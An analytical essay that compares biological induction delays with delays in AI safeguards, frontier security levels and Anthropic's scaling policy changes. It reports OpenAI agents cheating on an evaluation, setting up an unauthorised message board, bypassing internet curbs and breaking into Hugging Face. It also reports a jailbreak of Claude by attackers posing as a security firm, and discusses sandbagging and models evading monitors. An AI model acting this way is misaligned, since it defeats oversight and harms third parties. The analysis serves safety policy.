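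RAND has since qualified its judgement for data centres that only run finished models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could implement an SL5 centre of this kind now with proven technologies. The centre would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions may suit a government agency that wants to use a model securely, but they would not protect a model like Astra during training, when its developer changes it every day. Proven technology also shortens only the research, not the construction.

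Some of the delay is outside a developer's control. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments can provide the counterintelligence and some of the physical isolation that SL5 requires. Algorithmic knowledge is harder still to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that valuable methods are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A thief who learned such methods might need less time and computing power to build a comparable model, even without stealing the weights.

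Building safeguards also takes longer in a small company. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, describes a concern that a frontier developer with 30 employees might have to stop all its other work to build the security its policy required. Painter also argues that if-then commitments make managers hire security staff earlier, because they see that security could one day delay the next model.

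All of these figures are forecasts, since nobody has built a full SL5 facility for frontier AI. Experts disagree most about the highest levels. Some whom RAND consulted thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Developers face a much shorter delay if the first group is right, but if the second is right, a safeguard that depends on keeping weights from such states will never be ready.

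### Delay set against growth

Padilla and Adolph's comparison of delay with the speed of environmental change also applies directly to AI, where the environment changes because models improve. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a delay of *t* months. The table shows growth for doubling times of four and eight months. Four months is fairly fast, a little shorter than AISI's estimate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks.

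| Delay | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, roughly Astra's time from finding to release | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months, the task force's target for activating SL5 | 2.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 20 months, from the first ASL-3 text to its activation | 32-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 3 years, the longer estimate for Nevo's programme | 512-fold | 23-fold |
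| 5 years, the estimate in SecurityWeek | About 33,000-fold | About 180-fold |

The trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for five years, so the bottom rows mainly show how unreliable any plan over such a period would be. The 20 months also differ from the other delays because no model needed ASL-3 when Anthropic first described it, so most of that interval was time to prepare rather than time without a necessary defence. But Anthropic wrote the description with 2023 models in mind and had to apply it to a model that was perhaps 32 times further along by this measure.

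By the same arithmetic, a developer has to start building a safeguard by the time capability reaches 1/2^(*t*/*d*) of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of four months, this is 84% for a safeguard that takes a month to build and about 3% for one that takes 20 months. A good test might detect that a model is at 84% of the dangerous level. At 3%, a test of the dangerous capability would probably show nothing, so the developer would have to rely on a forecast. Waiting for an evaluation is therefore a reasonable policy for monitoring and classifiers that a company can extend in weeks, but a poor one for chips and data centres.

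These factors describe measured capability, not danger. The usual measure is a time horizon, or length of task, and danger need not grow in proportion to it. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 20 hours and is worthless unless completed. Doubling the horizon from two hours to four might make almost no difference, while doubling it from 10 hours to 20 could make the attack practical.

Other obstacles do not shrink as the horizon grows. A model that can work alone for a week still cannot pipette, and a novice who follows its advice may ruin a culture without noticing. A hacker faces fewer such obstacles, so the same increase in task length probably adds more danger in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders also use the models. OpenAI is reporting the two new flaws that Astra found during the V8 test to the software's maintainers, and once they release a fix, attackers will have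 two fewer flaws to exploit.

Danger can also grow faster than a model's time horizon. Astra needed far fewer tokens than its predecessor to produce a working exploit, which would let an attacker with a fixed budget attempt many more attacks, even if none took longer than before. OpenAI cited the flaws Astra had found and the attacks it had built from them when explaining why it had designated the model as Critical, but gave no time horizon.

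## Whether attackers exploit the delay

A delay in raising a defence does harm only if an attacker acts before the defence is up. Natural enemies have several ways of doing this, and most have a possible counterpart in AI. Human attackers may not exploit the delay, because they would have to know about it, be able to act in time and want what they could gain.

### How natural enemies use a slow defence

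One way to exploit the delay is to multiply before the defence takes effect. Duneau, Ferdy and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic variation in the initial phase of bacterial infection*, injected fruit flies with controlled doses of bacteria. Some species of bacteria killed every fly within a day, and others killed almost none. *Providencia rettgeri* killed only some of the flies, even when they had the same genes, age and surroundings. For the first six to eight hours, it multiplied in every fly about as fast as it does in laboratory broth. After that, the immune response held the bacteria at a low level in some flies, which lived on with a chronic infection, while in the rest the bacteria kept multiplying until the fly died.

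Duneau and colleagues explain the split with three quantities: how fast the bacteria grow, how long the fly takes to control them, and a tipping point beyond which it can't regain control. They inferred the tipping point from a model. If *n* bacteria enter, the tipping point is *N*, and the number doubles every *d* hours, the response has to work within

*d* × log₂(*N*/*n*) hours.

Suppose that 1,000 bacteria enter a fly, their number doubles every 40 minutes and the tipping point is a million. The fly then has 6.6 hours, so a response that takes effect would save it at six hours but not at seven. Graham and Tate (2017), in *Are we immune by chance?*, a commentary on the experiment, point out that small random differences in how quickly the response starts can decide whether a fly lives. If only 100 bacteria enter, the fly has 8.9 hours.

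An enemy can also suppress its host's response to attack. The saliva of the corn earworm, a caterpillar, contains the enzyme glucose oxidase. *ATP Hydrolyzing Salivary Enzymes of Caterpillars Suppress Plant Defenses* describes earlier experiments in which this enzyme suppressed the rise in nicotine that damage causes in tobacco plants. But Tian, Peiffer and colleagues (2012), in *Salivary Glucose Oxidase from Caterpillars*, found that the same saliva triggers defences in tomato plants, so the effect depends on the host.

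The corn earworm also responds to jasmonate and salicylate, two signalling chemicals that a damaged plant produces to switch on its defence genes. The caterpillar has an induction delay too, because it makes more detoxifying enzymes only when it needs them, and toxins can harm it in the meantime. *Jasmonate and salicylate induce expression of herbivore cytochrome P450 genes* (Li, Schuler and Berenbaum, 2002) showed that the plant's two signals activate four of the caterpillar's genes associated with detoxification before or while the plant makes its toxins.

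The early response protects the caterpillar. Science News' *Spying on Plant Defenses* reports that caterpillars exposed to the two signals grew faster on celery leaves and were more likely to survive than unexposed ones. Many plants with very different toxins begin their defence with the same signals, which may help explain how the corn earworm can live on more than 100 plant species. How the insect detects the signals was still unknown in 2020, according to *A gustatory receptor tuned to the steroid plant hormone brassinolide*. The response can also harm the caterpillars, as Zeng, Wen and colleagues found that the signals made aflatoxin, a poison from mould, more harmful to them, possibly because some of the enzymes involved in the response make it more toxic.

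An attacker that meets a new defence can leave. Tiffin, Inouye and Underwood (2006), in *Induction and herbivore mobility affect the evolutionary escalation of plant defence*, modelled plants whose defence starts some time after an attack. Some herbivores in the model stay on the plant where they land. Others move to a better plant, without penalty, once the defence appears.

Let *b* be the fraction by which the defence reduces feeding, *a* the share of the plant's life during which herbivores attack, and *t* the delay as a share of the plant's life (the paper uses other letters). With one herbivore per plant, a new defence spreads if its cost is below a limit that follows from the paper's equations. The last column uses *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.1.

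| Defence | Herbivores | Highest cost at which the defence spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Either kind | *ab*(2 − *b*) | 0.375 |
| On demand | Stuck on the plant | *b* | 0.5 |
| On demand | Able to move | *b*(2 − *b*(*a* − *t*)/*a*) | 0.8 |

A plant gains more from a late defence if its enemies then go elsewhere. (According to the paper's abstract, defences spread more easily against herbivores that cannot move, but the paper's equations give the opposite result for defence on demand.) This harms the plant's neighbours. In the same example, if 90% of plants have the defence, each undefended plant gets 56% more herbivores than it would if no plant had it.

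### When enemies evolve against the sensor

Enemies also adapt to the defences they meet. *Coevolutionary feedback elevates constitutive immune defence* (Kamiya, Oña and colleagues, 2016) simulated 2,000 hosts and 2,000 parasites over 10,000 generations. Each host had a receptor to detect parasites, two proteins to eliminate them, and another protein that could keep those two active when no parasite was present. In one version, the receptor detected only parasites whose molecular sequence matched its own closely enough. Parasites that escaped detection left more offspring, so the parasites became more varied and the hosts detected fewer of them. The hosts then evolved a higher level of constant defence to compensate.

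In another version, the parasites evolved to resist one of the proteins that eliminate them. This barely changed the balance between constant defence and defence on demand.

The result suggests that, for AI, the value of constant safeguards depends on whether attackers learn to beat the safeguard or the sensor that triggers it. A new jailbreak defeats the safeguard, so switching it on earlier would not help. A model that underperforms in tests defeats the sensor, which is a reason to keep safeguards on regardless of test results. In the simulation, attacks also had to be frequent for hosts to shift to constant defence. When hosts rarely met a parasite, constant defence was not worth maintaining even though detection worked badly, and they evolved to tolerate infection, which is not an option with a pandemic.

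Constant defence can let enemies adapt sooner. *Induced plant defence and the evolution of counter-defences in herbivores* (Gardner and Agrawal, 2002) presents a model in which defence on demand could delay herbivores' adaptation and keep their numbers down for more than 50 generations longer than constant defence, although the plants produced much less of it. This supports Harvell's claim that hosts gain from a camouflaged defence. Similarly, attackers can practise all year against a classifier that is always running. But the developer can also use that time to find the classifier's faults, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for activating ASL-3 early.

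### The argument applied to AI

The claim that attackers will exploit the delay in AI safeguards rests on four premises:

1. There is a window of exposure between the arrival of a dangerous capability and working safeguards.
2. Attackers can recognise it.
3. They can act before it closes.
4. What they gain outlasts it.

The first premise holds for thieves and for a model that acts without authorisation, but a developer can prevent early public misuse by holding back the release.

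Recognising the window is harder, although developers publish their thresholds and sometimes announce that a model may have crossed one. A thief could infer from OpenAI's announcement about Astra and the pause in some of its work that the model was worth stealing and that its protection was incomplete. Published policies also describe many of the safeguards in advance, so attackers can prepare for them, much as the corn earworm prepares for toxins.

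But a developer can announce a capability only after detecting it, so the announcement can't help outsiders during the first part of the window. It also doesn't reveal where the weights are or which controls are missing. In Astra's case, OpenAI tightened its controls as it made the announcement, so part of the defence was in place when attackers got the signal.

An attacker who knows nothing about the window may still strike during it by chance. Suppose that capable thieves make one attempt a year on average, at random times, and that any attempt during a 75-day window succeeds. The chance of a theft in that window is about 19%. A thief who knew the dates could wait for them and be certain to succeed, so in this example publicity could raise the risk about fivefold. Publicity would make almost no difference to the risk from a group that tries every week. Keeping thresholds secret, however,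 would prevent outsiders from checking whether a developer had kept its promises.

The clearest evidence on whether attackers can act in time concerns Mythos, a model Anthropic released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. They had used it regularly since, though not for cybersecurity purposes, and Anthropic was investigating possible access through a contractor's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026), also relying on Bloomberg, reported two days later that the group still had access.

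Bloomberg's account depends on one unnamed person and documents that its reporters saw. If it is right, outsiders needed less than a day to gain access to the model. They did not need a delay in the safeguards, because the restriction on access was already in place and failed. They used the model, but nobody has reported that they took its weights. Stealing weights probably takes longer, but a state could break into a developer's network months ahead and leave only the last step for the period before the safeguards take effect.

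Stolen weights clearly satisfy the fourth premise, because safeguards that a developer adds later do not recall them. Viruses that persist in the body show how much an early foothold can matter. *Prevention of SIVmac251 reservoir seeding in rhesus monkeys by early antiretroviral therapy* describes an experiment with SIV, a relative of HIV. The researchers infected 20 monkeys and gave them the same daily drugs for six months, but started at different times. After they stopped the drugs, the virus returned as follows:

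| Start of treatment | Monkeys in which the virus returned |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after infection | 0 of 5 |
| 1 day | 1 of 5 |
| 2 days | 3 of 5 |
| 3 days | 5 of 5 |

By the third day, the virus had established itself in long-lived immune cells, where drugs do not remove it. The groups are too small for reliable percentages on the intermediate days, but the difference between none and all is unlikely to be chance. The experiment used drugs rather than the animals' own inducible defences, so it shows only that a strong defence can arrive too late to undo what has already happened.

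If someone misuses a model on the developer's own service, the developer can close the account, but the person keeps any weapon instructions they have already received.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Two well-documented incidents show what attackers have done so far. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service, which it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025). *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, reports that the group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation without human help, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded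 before Anthropic stopped the campaign.

The group used a publicly available model with its safeguards on, and got past them by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. It therefore did not exploit a delay between a model reaching a threshold and its safeguards being activated. Its deception was more like the corn earworm's saliva, which suppresses an alarm, than like bacteria that outgrow an immune response. Anthropic's policy also had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so no evaluation result could have required ASL-3 safeguards against them.

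The campaign supports the third premise. Anthropic's measurements had shown models' cyber capabilities doubling every six months, and it had recently argued that they had become useful for real attacks. A state-linked group was using them on a large scale at about the same time. At least one capable attacker can therefore use a new capability about as soon as the model's developer recognises it. However, nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check how much of the work Claude did alone.

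### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second incident, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the attackers were OpenAI agents under evaluation. Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events began during the training of that model and others.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
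|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in an internal software store |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; the security team begins repairs that also erase the message board |
| 8 July | In resumed evaluations, agents regain internet access and set up a new board |
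| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

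The agents were trying to pass the evaluation and were looking for its answers in Hugging Face's datasets (Fortune, 2026). The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answers by cheating, but they had read that the grader also checked how they found them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

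Testing for a capability thus created the exposure. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, since a model that refuses tasks may look weaker than it is. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The agents that drove the incident also used extremely large amounts of reasoning. AISI's results show that larger testing budgets make it less likely that a test misses a capability, but here they also gave the agents more time to find a way out. A developer that makes its evaluation more sensitive may therefore also need a stronger sandbox, unlike a water flea, which takes no extra risk by sensing chemicals in the water.

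This comes closer than the espionage campaign to an attack during the induction delay, because it happened while OpenAI was still finding out what its models could do. It still does not show an attacker using the gap between a threshold and its safeguards. OpenAI already treated some of its models as High in cybersecurity and had monitors that could have detected the agents, but had not applied those monitors to these evaluations. Nothing in the agents' published reasoning suggests that they knew or cared about a policy threshold.

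OpenAI was slow to respond to warnings. More than six weeks passed between the observations in late May and the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The cue had reached one part of the company without triggering a defence in another. Outsiders know little more because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the two independent research firms that analysed the incident, to examine only 7 to 13 July.

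### Moving to an easier target

If one developer eliminates the delay in its own safeguards, attackers may just move to another developer. A user blocked by one company's classifier can open an account with another in minutes, so the assumption that attackers can switch targets freely is nearly true for misuse. It is much less true for thieves, who may have spent months getting into one company's network.

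Attackers can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Estimates from 2026 put these about four months behind the best closed models overall, and four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If time horizons double every four months, an attacker who switches to an open model loses half of the closed model's time horizon with a four-month lag and about 70% with a seven-month lag. That could rule out an attack that only the newest models can complete. But an attacker who is willing to wait a few months gets the same capability in an open model and can remove any safeguards by retraining it. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will "soon" reach the abilities that its agents showed in July.

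The lag therefore limits how long a developer's safeguards can keep a capability from attackers. If the safeguards take 75 days to start working, and an equally capable open model appears four months after the closed model acquired the capability, the safeguards protect against that capability for only about a month and a half. A short delay matters more when the lag is short, because it uses up a larger share of the time the safeguards could have been useful.

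It also weakens the fourth premise. A thief keeps stolen weights for good, but they provide little advantage once anyone can download something as capable. The theft has brought the danger forward by a few months. Those months could still be very valuable, since software companies could use them to repair flaws and governments to prepare. Strong security that takes years to build is also worthwhile, because it would protect each new model while it is ahead of the open ones.

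Both estimates are averages, and neither is specific to biology. The lag could be longer for the tasks that matter most in an attack. A model can match another on published tests and still be less reliable over a long operation, so the averages may make open models look more dangerous than they are.

Tiffin and colleagues' result about neighbours also implies that if attackers simply move to less protected companies, one developer's safeguards protect its own models without reducing the total number of attacks. Some attackers will give up instead, especially novices who depend on one familiar service, which lowers the total. Common rules for all developers would leave fewer easy targets among companies, but would not affect weights that people have already downloaded.

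### Parasites, thieves and models in training

Biology gives reason to expect that enemies will exploit a delay if it recurs often enough. Parasite variants that happen to act before the host responds leave more offspring, so they become more common over many generations. The delays in AI safeguards have occurred only a few times, with different models and controls each time, so attackers have not had the chance to adapt to them in this way.

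Human attackers may be able to exploit a new weakness much faster than parasites, because they can plan rather than evolve over generations. A state can read a policy, predict when the next model will finish training and prepare for a window that has never occurred before. Planning also makes people harder to predict, because they won't exploit a weakness if they aren't watching for it, lack the skills or have an easier way to get the same thing. The espionage group, for example, didn't need to steal weights or wait for a gap because it could deceive a model that was already on sale.

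Models in training resemble evolving parasites more closely than human attackers do, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not the developer intended it. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. Kamiya and colleagues' result about sensors may therefore apply to training. If training rewards behaviour that the monitors miss, it will tend to produce models that the monitors cannot detect, and the developer will need protection that does not depend on detection.

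The comparison with biological defences is more useful for predicting where human attackers could do lasting damage than whether they will attack. It suggests that the main danger during the delay is theft of model weights, because later safeguards cannot reverse it. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone exploiting the delay between a capability threshold and its safeguards, but this is weak evidence of safety. If attackers exploited a third of such delays and there had been three so far, the chance of seeing no case would still be about 30%. A successful thief would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

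## Preparing early, and pausing when safeguards are late

A developer can shorten the window of exposure by starting work on its safeguards before an evaluation shows they are needed, or by keeping some of them on for every model. If the safeguards are still late, it can pause work on the model until they are ready.

### Priming in plants

Priming is partial preparation that lets an organism mount its full defence faster when the cue arrives. A primed plant produces few defensive chemicals until something attacks it, and then responds sooner or more strongly than an unprimed one.

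In *Costs and benefits of priming for defense in Arabidopsis*, van Hulten and colleagues (2006) measured the drawbacks of priming and of direct defence in a small cress, a standard laboratory plant. They used BABA, an amino acid that primes the plant at low doses and switches its defences on directly at high doses. In healthy plants, the low dose slowed growth slightly and did not affect seed production, while the high dose greatly reduced both. To check whether BABA was simply toxic, they also gave it to a mutant that cannot respond to one of the plant's main defence signals. The mutant was unharmed, which suggests that the defence itself caused the losses.

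They then infected plants with a bacterium or a mildew. The primed plants were almost as well protected as those with fully active defences, and had higher fitness than either those plants or unprepared ones. Priming was therefore worthwhile for plants likely to encounter disease at some point, though the experiments did not test an attack that kills every unprepared plant.

The cost model from earlier can include priming. Suppose constant safeguards cost 10 a month, plain waiting costs 1, and waiting with preparation costs 2 but prevents 60% of the damage during the delay. The cheapest policy then depends on how far away the dangerous capability is:

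| Damage during the delay, without and with preparation | Constant safeguards are cheapest if the capability is | Preparation is cheapest if it is | Plain waiting is cheapest if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 8 | Less than 1 month away | 1 to 12 months away | More than 12 months away |
| 1,000 and 400 | Less than about 4 years away | About 4 to 50 years away | More than 50 years away |

For damage of 1,000, preparation shortens the limit for constant safeguards from nine years to about four. Preparation is also the best choice over a wide range of dates, which helps because nobody knows the date in advance.

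### Warnings, margins and early construction

Early-warning tests, such as those behind Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, help developers detect a capability sooner. They take relatively few resources to run, but they help only if models pass them a predictable time before becoming dangerous. In biology, models passed the quick tests well before anyone could tell whether the models were dangerous, so the results gave little idea of when they would become so.

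A safety margin fixes the distance in advance, as Anthropic did in 2023 with its margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of a year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a sixfold margin lasts 9.8 months. But a model may pass the warning level just after one round of tests and go unnoticed until the next, so the developer can rely only on what remains of the margin:

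| Time between tests | Shortest warning at ninefold growth a year | Shortest warning if progress doubles, to 81-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three months, as in the 2023 policy | 6.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Six months, as in the 2024 policy, if the margin had stayed | 3.8 months | 1.1 months |

Anthropic also required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, an increase that would take less than four months at that pace. Without this requirement, the last figure would be below zero.

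Every figure in the table allows enough time to extend existing monitoring, as OpenAI did for Astra in one to two months, but not enough to build a secure data centre. The margins also depend on danger keeping pace with effective compute, which it may not.

Building safeguards early shortens the remaining part of the delay and requires the most resources. Anthropic prepared its ASL-3 safeguards before it knew that a model needed them, and it now publicly sets itself similar targets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a February 2026 goal to find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The goal was partly meant to keep Anthropic ahead of state-sponsored attackers it might face later. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with reward programmes run between April and September,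 and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own result, but outsiders could read the goal and the deadline in advance.

Safeguards built early may protect against the wrong threat. A fly larva can stock immature blood cells because wasps have attacked its ancestors in the same way for many generations. But a developer that builds safeguards against theft may find that its first serious problem is a model that breaks out of a test. Early work is therefore safest on safeguards that are useful against several kinds of attacker, such as logs and access controls.

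### A permanent baseline

A baseline is a set of safeguards that stays on for every model, and developers add stronger ones at capability thresholds. Most hosts similarly combine constitutive and inducible defences. The baseline limits the damage when tests wrongly clear a model, and it is the only defence until the developer detects a capability.

The best baseline measures do little harm while they are on, and either take a long time to add or are useless if added late. Moderate protection of model weights qualifies because no later safeguard can recall a stolen copy. Monitoring of agents inside the company also qualifies. A broad biology classifier is a poor candidate because it blocks too many harmless requests.

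The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises to keep or improve are a floor of this kind, though only for models past its first weapons threshold. A company can also lower its floor. Anthropic's lower standard, ASL-2, used to include a commitment to protect models against distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic removed that commitment in October 2024, reasoning that models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. That is a fair argument for a defence on demand, but a floor exists partly in case such judgements are wrong.

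### Pausing as the fallback

An if-then commitment needs a rule for what happens if the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready. Without one, the developer either breaks its promise or has a reason to decide that the capability has not arrived. A promise to pause makes the commitment safe even if the safeguards are slow, as long as the pause begins promptly and covers whatever creates the exposure.

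Water fleas' nearest equivalent to a pause is hiding. Many *Daphnia* spend the day in deep, dark water where fish cannot see them, but they grow more slowly there because the water is colder and there is less food. Hiding works while the fish are hunting, but an animal that stayed down permanently would fall far behind in growth compared with those feeding above.

A developer also falls behind while it pauses. If its competitors' time horizons double every four months and it makes no progress, it falls behind by a factor of 1.4 in two months and 64 in two years. Pausing is therefore a believable fallback for safeguards that take weeks to prepare, but a promise to pause for chips and buildings that take years is hard to believe unless the developer has started early or its competitors must pause too.

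### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Until 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2 of the policy, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic could use faster or simpler interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers, passing questions on certain subjects to a less capable model, or moving the weights to an isolated network.

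If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. It would also not train an equally or more capable model until its security met the standard. These steps covered most of the window of exposure, but not the time before detection or any theft that had already happened.

The promise always had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. In 2024, Anthropic broadened this into the exception for less careful competitors that was still in version 2.2.

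### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but dropped the general promise to stop if future ones were late. It replaced that promise with a public roadmap, regular risk reports and a narrower promise to delay.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. Anthropic does not treat the goals as hard commitments, but it publicly grades its progress and says it will try not to lower goals merely because it cannot reach them.

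Risk reports come out every three to six months. Each must explain what the models can do, which safeguards are in place, how much risk remains and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The reports cover released models, as well as internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, splits the case on misalignment into separate claims so that critics can dispute one without disputing the whole case. Anthropic argues, for instance, that severe, hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. If it did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

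The promise to delay now depends on competitors. Version 3.4, the current text, describes these situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has one or loses its lead |
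| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar expense | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

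When Anthropic is in the lead, the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic's obligation to wait can therefore end when a competitor catches up, even if the safeguards are no closer to completion.

The defined term "highly capable" covers only models that pass Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model that passed the threshold for novel biological weapons but not the one for research would not trigger either promise to delay. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which may well be the most dangerous situation.

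Under version 2.2, doubt about a model was enough to require safeguards. But the new promises to delay apply only when there is clear or strong evidence about competitors, and companies keep much of that evidence secret. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic can still choose to delay but is not obliged to. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also said in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

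### The dispute over the change

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is strongest for misuse. A novice who cannot get help from one company's model may get it from another's, so a pause by one company prevents little. The argument is weaker for models that act without authorisation, because each dangerous model adds its own risk whatever competitors do, and its developer can remove much of that risk by not running it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own systems, and would have done so however careful other companies were.

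Anthropic could answer that a developer at the frontier does more for safety in the long run. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Mowshowitz points out that a company can set a good example from second place. He also considers Anthropic's example inadequate. Amodei replies to such doubts by citing Anthropic's record. He says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

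Anthropic also argues that its old policy gave it a reason not to conclude that a model had passed a high threshold, because that conclusion would have led to very burdensome safeguards or a pause. The size of the response could therefore distort how the company read the cue, which doesn't happen in water fleas. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a risk is high without automatically having to stop. It still has some reason to play the risk down, since admitting it could alarm customers and regulators.

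Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, which included a promise to delay if safeguards were not ready. He acknowledges that the biggest change in the new version is the move away from the implied promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, he defends the change by stressing how much effort ASL-3 took and arguing that the highest level of security is not currently possible, and he thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. They reply that if regulation is the only solution to the collective-action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

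Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more positively. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which it thought would mean falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much its own models added to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

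Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public and governments that a leading company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a risk report would have the same effect. They are less troubled than some critics because they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Others complain that Anthropic let people believe the promise was more binding than it was. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

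Outside review does not yet fill that gap. The policy requires it only if a report on a highly capable model omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review. The Trust gained that power in April 2026.

The critics are right that the commitment is weaker where it matters most for the induction delay. Anthropic was previously committed to pausing if safeguards were late, unless it invoked an exception. Now it publishes an explanation instead, unless one of the conditions for delay applies. The reports may give outsiders a much better idea of the danger, but they do not eliminate the period when a model has a dangerous capability and its safeguards are not ready.

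A common form of the collective-action argument is that Chinese companies might overtake American ones that slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each release for six more months, Chinese developers would also wait longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Cutting American companies' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it. These are rough estimates, and they support a delay by all American developers more than a pause by one.

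### Pauses in practice

In 2026, both companies paused more readily than their written promises suggested. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It confirmed the pause in November and described a "real competitive cost", but did not say how long the pause lasted. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI paused because an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot.

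According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI also shelved its planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This finding concerned how the model tended to behave, so a capability threshold would not have detected the problem. Of OpenAI's main pauses that year, only the August hold on Astra followed directly from a finding about dangerous capability.

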